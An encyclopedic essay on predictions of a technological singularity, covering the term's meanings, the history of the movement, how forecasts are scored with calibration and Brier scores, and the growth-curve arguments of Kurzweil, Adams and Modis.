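# Predictions of a technological singularity and the sociology of confident forecasting

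## What the singularity is, who predicts it and how a forecast is judged

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence and technical change transform human life beyond what anyone can now foresee. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and since the 1980s a movement of writers, engineers and investors has predicted it in earnest. Some advocates, the people who argue that a singularity is coming, hope it will end disease and poverty, while others fear it will end humanity. Sceptics doubt that it is coming, that it is near, or that anyone can predict when it will come.

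Some advocates have said that the singularity is certain, or named the year it will happen. These statements are forecasts, but the ordinary methods for checking forecasts are awkward to apply to them, partly because "singularity" has never had one agreed meaning.

### Three meanings of the word

Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and found three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI who had helped found the Singularity Institute, had already made the same division. He also distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one in each group.

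The inventor Ray Kurzweil presents the version called accelerating change in his books. Its core claim is that technology helps to make better technology, so change speeds up, and people who expect the next fifty years to bring only as much change as the last fifty will guess too low. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that a forecaster can use to predict when machines will pass a given threshold.

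An exponential curve has no special point, though, so a singularity date based on one depends on which threshold the forecaster picks. Sandberg discusses a simple model in which knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially and is finite at every date, but if φ is even slightly above 1, it reaches infinity at a definite moment, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hardly anyone expects knowledge to become literally infinite, but Sandberg thinks such a model may still describe growth well until some factor outside the model intervenes.

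In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

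The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote the argument as premises that a critic can deny one at a time:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition that nothing, such as a war or a deliberate ban, gets in the way. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also assumes that intelligence is a quantity we can compare across minds, but grants that a critic might reject this.

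Much of the dispute is about the third premise. A machine slightly better than its designers might manage only a smaller improvement. Yudkowsky compares the process to nuclear fission. To keep growing, it needs each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until it meets physical limits. Good's reasoning makes it plausible that better designers make better machines, but it doesn't show whether the average is above 1.

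Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion"; either could happen without the other. He traces the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite if physics allowed it.

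The horizon meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point "where our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that a person would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. The example gives limited support to the strong form, because a spectator who cannot predict any of the moves may still correctly predict who will win.

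Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, a writer might extend today's computing trends past the arrival of superhuman AI and describe life in 2099. If the horizon claim is right, nobody can know what life will be like then. If the intelligence explosion claim is right, the trend will have broken long before, since machines would then set the pace of research. A forecaster can consistently give a date for the singularity and call what follows unknowable. Vinge largely does this, offering only analogies for the aftermath, such as the rise of humankind. Anyone who describes the decades after the singularity in detail needs a reason to think they are more predictable than Vinge supposed.

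### The movement and its organisations

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial to the mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam described the idea in one sentence, without giving a date or mentioning thinking machines. Vinge later said that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

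Ulam's memorial also briefly assesses von Neumann as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history, perhaps because of his work on game theory.

Good's paper attracted little notice among academics when it appeared. Vinge introduced the term "singularity" for the idea in a 1983 magazine piece, and his 1993 essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA spread it much further. One place people discussed the idea in the 1990s was the email list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge and Yudkowsky, debated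 the singularity there for about two weeks, starting with the question of whether humans could understand their "posthuman" successors. The Extropians' FAQ had once defined the singularity differently, as the moment when technical development is fastest, just before it begins to slow.

Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and returned to it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. The movement already had an organisation when the first book appeared, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity. Within a year he had begun to worry that great intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent, and he turned to the problem of how to make one benevolent.

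From 2006 the Institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it launched with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University, an unaccredited school in Silicon Valley that opened in 2009 and taught courses on new technologies. *The Singularity Wars*, an essay by a follower of the Institute, argued that the two organizations shared almost nothing but the word "singularity". Yudkowsky's institute worried about an intelligence explosion, while Kurzweil's school encouraged accelerating change, mostly in the near term.

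In December 2012 the school bought the Summit, and the Institute agreed to give up its name. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said in a press release, which appears in 33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012), that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) attributed the change to brand confusion and added that researchers had said they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded too narrow or partisan. *The Singularity Wars* proposed that people stop using the word "singularity" altogether.

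According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, no longer use the word "singularity" much. They write instead about an intelligence explosion, or a "takeoff" that may be hard (sudden) or soft (gradual). The ideas gained support. By July 2022 the renamed institute had received over $14.7 million from a single grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. AI companies call Good's loop "recursive self-improvement".

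In 2026, heads of AI companies began talking about the singularity again. Harsh Shivam compiles their statements in *AI singularity explained*. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. In July, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both declared that it had arrived. Altman had been more guarded a year earlier, when he described a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code unaided. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech to economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in *Import AI 477* (2026), and wrote that the early stages of the singularity had begun.

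### How to judge a forecast

These declarations are hard to judge as right or wrong. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports a reply from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that the singularity had not arrived and that Altman did not believe it had either, since Altman's forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. TechCentral then questioned two South African experts, the investor Steven Boykey Sidley and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman. They agreed that the test was whether AI systems were improving themselves, but disagreed about whether AI had passed it.

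Forecasters try to prevent such quarrels with resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. "AI will improve itself by 2030" has no such criteria, and a usable version would specify the system's task, how much human help it may have, who will judge the result and on what day. But a precise test may miss part of what people cared about, so a machine can pass it without the wider change the forecaster had in mind.

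The forecaster must also attach a probability. Someone who gives an event a 95% chance expects to be wrong one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little. Over many forecasts, a judge can check calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and results. About nine in ten of the claims a person made at 90% should have come true. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

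The Brier score rewards calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. To calculate it, a judge squares the difference between each forecast's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and then averages the squares. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 95% and is wrong scores 0.95², or about 0.90, on that forecast.

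| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knows nothing can guarantee a score of 0.25 by always saying 50%. A forecaster who always says 95% does better than that only if they are right more than 72.5% of the time. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the expected score. If events happen with frequency p and a forecaster gives them probability q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. For example, if eight of ten claims come true, stating 95% for each gives an average score of 0.18, while stating 80% gives 0.16.

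A sensible starting point for q is the base rate, or how often events of that type have happened in the past. Vinge reported the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Judged by that record, a new claim deserves a low probability. But the base rate depends on which past events are used for comparison. Vinge compared the singularity to the rise of human life on Earth, which happened once and so gives no useful frequency. A base rate can also go out of date when the underlying process changes, as cautious forecasters of AI discovered after 2022.

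Singularity forecasts are also hard to judge because the event would happen at most once and some of the predicted dates are decades away. One result is little evidence of anyone's calibration. Anyone judging these forecasts therefore has to rely largely on the same people's smaller, earlier predictions, and assume that skill at those carries over to predicting the singularity.

A date without a probability does not allow even this much scoring. Suppose a writer says only that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, and 2035 ends without it. The score is 0.25 if the writer meant that the chances were even by then, and 0.90 if the writer was 95% sure. The writer gave no probability, so the judge would have to invent one. The judge could instead measure the error in years, but only once the event has happened, and that measure ignores the writer's confidence.

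Stating a likelihood in words is better than stating none. Good wrote, in a passage that Vinge quotes, that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That gives a deadline and a probability of at least just over 50%, so his score for the miss is at least 0.25, and higher if he was more confident than his words implied. Cautious forecasters can be just as vague. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. If it arrives by 2040, his score will be 0.90 if "surprised" meant a 5% chance, and 0.49 if it meant 30%.

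## What advocates wrote and how certain they said they were

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces the main passage, which begins, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." After that, Vinge wrote, the world will pass far beyond human understanding. He was certain that the singularity would come, but he said only that it would come "soon" and that people could not know what it would be like.

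Vinge remarked that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to slow progress and keep the world intelligible. He therefore seems to have expected the singularity before about 2083 unless a catastrophe intervened. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study by two political scientists at Georgetown University, calls Vinge's piece the first published statement that the singularity was inevitable. Fisher and Severini add that he was surer that the singularity would happen than of how. He wrote that nobody could yet predict the technical process, and that this was not important.

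### Whether it will come

People usually quote Vinge's 1993 essay from its abstract, which says the human era will end shortly after people gain the means to create superhuman intelligence. In the body, Vinge was less sure and wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all". He described an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the hardware could be short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work, and the resulting machines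 would be very powerful but never "wake up".

Vinge was certain only that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Later in the essay he called the singularity "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. On this argument, the chance of a singularity is the chance that it is possible, multiplied by the chance that people will build it if they can. Vinge put the second chance close to one and left the first open.

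Vinge could be firmer when he answered critics. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that real intelligence depends on unknown physics in living neurons. Damien Broderick's *Excerpts from The Spike* reports Vinge's reply that if neurons use a physical trick, engineers can learn it too, which might add decades but would not change the outcome. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had accepted that the singularity might never come if Penrose was right.

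Some of the certainty readers find in Vinge's essay came from editing. In the original, Vinge introduced his main claim, that a change as great as the arrival of humans was close, with "I argue in this paper". An edited version, *Technological Singularity*, omits those words and states the claim as fact.

Vinge expressed doubt more openly in his later talks. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" and suggested it could fail because the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) imagined that this leads to an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which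 huge software projects collapse, demand for faster chips dries up, and by 2040 elderly enthusiasts wander around their retirement homes asking where the singularity is.

In both talks he still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. This only ranks it above the other non-catastrophic outcomes, which is consistent with almost any probability. Someone who gave the singularity a 90% chance could make the same claim as someone who gave catastrophe 40%, the singularity 25%, and two other futures 20% and 15%.

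Kurzweil left much less room for doubt. In a talk for the website Edge, which Fisher and Severini date to 2001, he said it was "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution" to progress ever faster. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called that destiny "the Singularity". He bases this on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technical progress as a whole grows exponentially. He traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe. Fisher and Severini explain that Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. A technology that stops improving is therefore no evidence against him, which helps explain why he can sound so certain.

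Fisher and Severini call the belief that AI will inevitably transform society "strong transformationalism", and the belief that it will probably do so "weak transformationalism". They put Vinge and Kurzweil in the strong camp. Their main example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, former head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2009 paper, Bostrom wrote that the arrival of what he calls "posthumanity" depends on whether present trends in technology continue and whether superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, is technically feasible. He thought both were likely, but that no one could guarantee either in advance. The two uncertainties compound, so someone who gives each condition an 80% chance and thinks they are independent should give the two together only 64%.

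Vinge doesn't fit the strong camp well. In his 1993 essay, he left both of Bostrom's conditions open, since he thought hardware trends might flatten and thinking machines might prove impossible. But he considered it inevitable that people would build such a machine once they could.

### When it will come

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Because "thirty years" means a later date each time someone repeats it, he also gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes for a July 2010 talk, Vinge (2010) reported that friends were asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and he repeated the same range in reply.

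Vinge allowed more time in *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University lists under January 1995. Asked where he would go in a time machine, he chose fifty years ahead, which would be 2045. He said the singularity would have happened by then if his ideas were true, and that otherwise fifty years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not happen.

Secondary sources confuse these dates. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* piece to January 1993, but Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates it to January 1983. Vinge said "soon" ten years before he named any years, but the wrong date makes that vague prediction and the window of 2005 to 2030 look like parts of one forecast, made within a few months.

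Kurzweil has given two dates and kept to both. In his first book, published in 1990, he predicted that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. In 1999 he narrowed this to the claim that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must communicate by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He repeated the claim in 2005 and again in 2024, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, where he wrote that passing a valid test would show a human command of language and common sense. He also has a bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he says are much harder than other versions. The 2029 forecast therefore has a deadline and resolution criteria, but no stated probability. A bet at even stakes would show only that he put the chance above one-half.

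Kurzweil's other date, 2045 for the singularity itself, is much harder to check. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as saying he had "set" that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, a review of his 2005 book, quotes him calling the singularity "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that he ties the date to the point when the computing hardware produced is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Its reviewers saw no reason for the disruption to wait for that threshold, since Kurzweil's own predictions for the early 2030s already seemed disruptive enough.

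Before Kurzweil, the historian Henry Adams also derived a date from a growth curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how fast coal output was doubling. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

In 2024 Kurzweil softened the wording slightly, writing that long-term trends "suggest" the singularity will come "around" 2045 and that "we have kept on schedule". He treats the fixed dates as a merit, and told Futurism that 2029 was "the consistent date I've predicted". The dates may have stayed the same because events have gone as he expected, which depends on how his shorter-range predictions turned out, or because new evidence has little influence on them. Most forecasters who learn from events would move a date at least slightly over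 a quarter of a century.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and took his dates from surveys of experts instead. On Fisher and Severini's reading, he concluded from these surveys that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. They argue that he thereby brought back, unnoticed, the strong assumptions behind the arguments he had rejected. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and in the more recent survey only 31% of those invited replied. People who think human-level AI is a fantasy have little reason to attend such a conference or answer such a survey. Ideas like Kurzweil's were common among those who did, so their estimates may partly reflect his curves.

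Selection of this kind is a real problem, and Fisher and Severini acknowledge that Bostrom and his co-author on the surveys, Vincent Müller, pointed it out. But knowing who answered is not enough to establish why they answered as they did. Fisher and Severini first write that singularitarian influence was "possibly overrepresented" in the surveys, but by the end of the same paragraph they write that strong arguments "have continued to serve as the basis" for the weak camp's probabilities. To establish the second claim, someone would have to ask the respondents for their reasons, or compare their dates with those of AI researchers recruited elsewhere.

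Fisher and Severini's claim about the premises is better supported. Bostrom, like Kurzweil, thinks technical progress will probably continue, but he treats this as a condition that could fail, which limits how confident he can be. Fisher and Severini also overstate what someone who expects AGI soon has to assume. They define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they hold that anyone who expects it soon must argue that technology will keep improving exponentially. Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 does need that assumption, but a researcher who thinks present methods are only a few years of ordinary progress short of AGI doesn't have to make it.

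### What it will be like

Vinge never claimed to know what would follow the singularity. In the 2007 talk he wrote that events after it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In 2010 he asked himself whether anyone had learned more about that world, and answered no. He did list possibilities, which in 1993 included human extinction and a world in which minds equivalent to ours were components of larger systems.

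Kurzweil's 2005 book describes the same period in detail. He predicted that people will live as long as they want and fully understand human thought, and that there will be no distinction between human and machine. By 2100, he wrote, the machine part of people's minds will outperform the unaided brain by a factor of "trillions of trillions". He also expected technology to realise essentially all the magic in the Harry Potter books within a few decades, except perhaps time travel. Kurzweil acknowledged the objection that people cannot foresee what much greater minds will do. He replied that humans can build models of reality in their heads, and that scientists had already modelled parts of the brain. This supports the idea that people can come to understand their own intelligence, but it only weakly supports predictions about what a far greater intelligence would choose to do.

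By 2024 Kurzweil had conceded much of the point. In the introduction to his new book he wrote, "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity," although he still expected people to have extended their minds millions of times over by 2045. His prediction of a better life was also conditional. If people can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, they will transform life for the better by 2045, but if they fail, "our very survival is in question". His 2005 book also had a chapter on dangers. The jacket of the new book's British edition omits the condition and describes Kurzweil as arguing that "we can and will transform life on Earth profoundly for the better".

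| Author and date | That it will come | When | What it will be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1983 | Certain | "Soon" | Unknowable |
| Vinge, 1993 | Certain, if it is possible at all | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Unknowable; extinction is one possibility |
| Vinge, 2005–2010 | Most likely outcome short of catastrophe | Same window, restated in 2010 | Unknowable |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Certain; "destiny" | 2045 | Described in detail |
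| Kurzweil, 2024 | "On schedule" | "Around 2045" | Uncertain; good only if people manage the risks |
| Bostrom, 2009 and 2014 | Likely, on two conditions | Likely by mid-century, as Fisher and Severini read him | Possibly catastrophic |

Vinge and Kurzweil were dating different events. Vinge meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, while Kurzweil meant the point when people have merged with their machines and multiplied their own intelligence. Kurzweil's date for that, 2045, falls fifteen years after Vinge's window ends, but his comparable date is 2029, which falls inside it. Their real disagreement is about what anyone can know of the world afterwards.

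### How advocates put it now

Some recent advocates write much as Kurzweil did. In a 2021 essay, Altman proposed "Moore's Law for everything". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Fisher and Severini quote Altman describing a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". They find the same confidence in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman distances himself from the singularity movement and at times explains progress through demand, falling costs and the incentives of company heads. These causes could weaken, but Fisher and Severini say he still treats the result as inevitable.

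Others speak of risk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Fisher and Severini note that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Such a warning does not call the disaster inevitable, because people may be able to avert it. But a warning that gives a date also implies a view about when AI will become capable of causing the disaster. An advocate who says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years must think it at least as likely that an AI capable of taking over will exist by then.

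That forecast would have a deadline, unlike Vinge's 1983 forecast, but "high risk" is as vague as Chalmers's "surprised". One person might call a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale high, while another might use the word only for a chance of 60%. It is also unclear how much control an AI would need for the event to count as a takeover.

Advocates have used both the language of certainty and the language of probability for decades. In 1965, long before Kurzweil wrote of destiny, Good called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the century, and Vinge's doubts were in print by 1993. A writer who uses a word like "likely" or "risk" may be no less certain than one who doesn't. A better sign of uncertainty is whether the writer can name an observation that would lower the estimate. In 2005 Vinge listed symptoms to watch for if the singularity was not coming, including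 failing software projects and hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law, and anyone could look for those without waiting until 2030.

Early signs like these are especially important for forecasts of catastrophe. If an AI did take over, there might be no one left who could score the forecast, so judges may only get to score such predictions when they fail.

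## Growth curves as evidence for a date

A forecaster can turn a growth trend into a date with one line of arithmetic. Suppose the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys doubles every T years, and human-level intelligence needs R times what that sum buys today. Growing by a factor of R takes log₂(R) doublings, so the sum will buy enough computing power in T × log₂(R) years.

| Increase needed (R) | Doublings | Wait if T is 1 year | Wait if T is 2 years |
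|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-fold | 10 | 10 years | 20 years |
| Million-fold | 20 | 20 years | 40 years |
| Billion-fold | 30 | 30 years | 60 years |

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, dated machine intelligence by projecting when computing equivalent to a human brain would reach a given price. He assumed the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, each of which makes 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected that much computing to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. By about 2049, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of ten billion brains.

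Kurzweil added that even if his figure for the brain was wrong by orders of magnitude, the dates would move by relatively few years. His arithmetic is right. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than he thought, the forecast needs ten more doublings, which take ten years when T is one. Two people who disagree a thousand-fold about the brain can therefore give dates only a decade apart, which makes the dates look robust. A large enough error still matters. A minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop thought hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion, which would add 33 doublings, or 33 years at the same rate.

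Errors in the doubling time, T, matter more because the predicted wait is proportional to T. Kurzweil thought T was about one year and shrinking. He told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology was doubling in power every year and would improve a billion-fold in 25 years, which would take thirty doublings averaging ten months each.

Hardware has fallen behind this schedule. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It does about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit calculations per second, roughly 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. The low-precision arithmetic that neural networks mostly use narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. On Kurzweil's reasoning, a 240-fold shortfall is minor because eight more doublings would eliminate it. That would take eight years if the doubling time T is one year, or sixteen if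 it is two.

The formula also does not test whether computing power is enough for intelligence. If intelligence needs software that nobody knows how to write, no value of R will give the right date. Kurzweil accepted this, calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected researchers to get the software by copying the brain, and thought robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan it from inside by 2030. His date for human-level AI therefore also depended on a forecast about brain science, which he supported by extending a second trend in the resolution of brain scanners, which had been improving.

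### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derived exponential growth from two assumptions. He assumed that the computing power a unit of money buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. He also assumed that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Together these give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so both V and W grow exponentially.

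Kurzweil's data seemed to show growth faster than exponential. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. To explain this, he added spending on computing, N, which itself grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = cNW, so the growth rate also grows exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth.

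The solution he printed has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which simplifies to b^(cdt²) and so grows more slowly than a double exponential. This slip doesn't affect his dates, because his equations and the separate formula he fitted to the data both give a double exponential.

The result depends more on the assumption that V is proportional to W, which is equivalent to setting φ to exactly 1 in the equation gX^φ that Sandberg discusses. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative, on the grounds that independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But engineers may also find the easy improvements first, in which case φ is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. If φ is one-half, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. Kurzweil's derivation shows that proportionality produces exponential growth, but he has to rely on the historical record to show that the assumption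 holds.

The record of regular growth is good for computing but much weaker for technology in general. Kurzweil himself mentions that growth in computing may be so regular because, in the view of IBM's Randy Isaac, Moore's law is a set of goals the industry works towards. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his "exponential theory of history". On the website Edge, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether any device from about 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This answer defends the curve for computing, but the theory of history also covers cells, language and the printing press, which can't be compared using a unit like calculations per dollar.

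Kurzweil nevertheless quantified progress as a whole. He wrote that its rate was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Steady doubling gives nearly 15,000 years, and his assumption that the doubling itself speeds up accounts for the rest.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In Sandberg's equation, setting φ to 1 gives exponential growth, dx/dt = ax, in which every doubling takes the same time. Setting φ to 2 gives hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = ax², in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A hyperbolic quantity that starts at x₀ has the value x₀/(1 − ax₀t) at time t, which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(ax₀). If x₀ is 1 and a is 0.02 per year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, and all the doublings together take 50 years.

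*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of Kurzweil, traces the name "singularity" to a point where growth becomes infinite, but Kurzweil's own curve has no such point. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite", and in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) he said the metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard for an outside observer to see past.

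Critics sometimes read Kurzweil as predicting hyperbolic growth. In *Appendix L*, Bess starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements amount to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil says the world would match them in the fourteen years after 2000, then again in seven, "and so on", which Bess thinks soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The second is about half the first, but later intervals shrink more slowly, and their sum grows without limit.

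Henry Adams made a similar jump from one kind of growth to the other. He based his law on world coal output, which had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. But to get a date, he assumed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 years and a final one of about four, ending in 1921. With a mechanical phase of 400 years, the end would come in about 2025. Both years have passed without his "straight line to infinity".

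Coal output did not stay on its exponential curve either. If it had kept doubling every ten years, it would have been about 4,000 times higher in 2020 than in 1900, but it was about ten times higher.

### Modis and the S-curve

Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve. The simplest is the logistic, X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential.

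The physicist Theodore Modis made this the centre of his case against Kurzweil. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) calculates how far the two curves differ. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a fraction p/(1 − p). That is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 33% at a quarter and 100% at half. Below a tenth, the scatter in most data hides the difference, so both curves fit well but imply very different futures. They also agree for the next few years, which helps explain how simple trend extrapolation could do well in a forecasting tournament.

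The same problem limits what a sceptic can learn from an S-curve. Modis fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of world population data and found that the population had reached 23% of its ceiling, but the estimate of that ceiling had an error of up to 75% in either direction.

To get round this, Modis argued that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth, just as a seedling is vulnerable to rabbits until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. He found that US oil production was at 7% of its ceiling when cars replaced horses, and that world population was at 8% when its explosive growth began. Computing already affected society, so he concluded that its ceiling could be at most about 14 times its present level. But he calculated these percentages after growth had gone far enough to show where the ceilings were. His own account of Moore's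 law contradicts the rule, because computers had plainly affected society by 1990, and doubling every two years made for a thousand-fold increase between then and 2010.

Modis made forecasts that anyone can now check, and most have failed.

| Forecast or fitted curve in Modis (2012) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per processor will rise less than eightfold, to under about 25 billion | Apple's M3 Max processor of 2023 has 92 billion |
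| Internet use has peaked at 72% of people in the US and will reach 33% outside the US and EU in ten years | About two-thirds of the world's people were online by 2024 |
| US economic growth will slow progressively from 2013 | Growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2014 to 2024, up from 1.8% in the ten years before |
| US oil production is well past the midpoint of its S-curve | Annual output passed its 1970 record in 2018 |

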